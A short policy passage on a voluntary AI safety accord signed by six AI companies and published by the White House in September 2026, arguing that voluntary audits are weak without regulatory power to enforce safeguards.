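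OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have signed a voluntary accord, which the White House published on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

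An audit under the accord could test a company's defences against theft, and a pilot could add a common scenario. But a voluntary system would be weakest when a result was bad, because the company could refuse an expensive safeguard or leave, as banks left their net zero alliance. A regulator that wanted to order safeguards or stop a training run would need that power before it ran the scenario.
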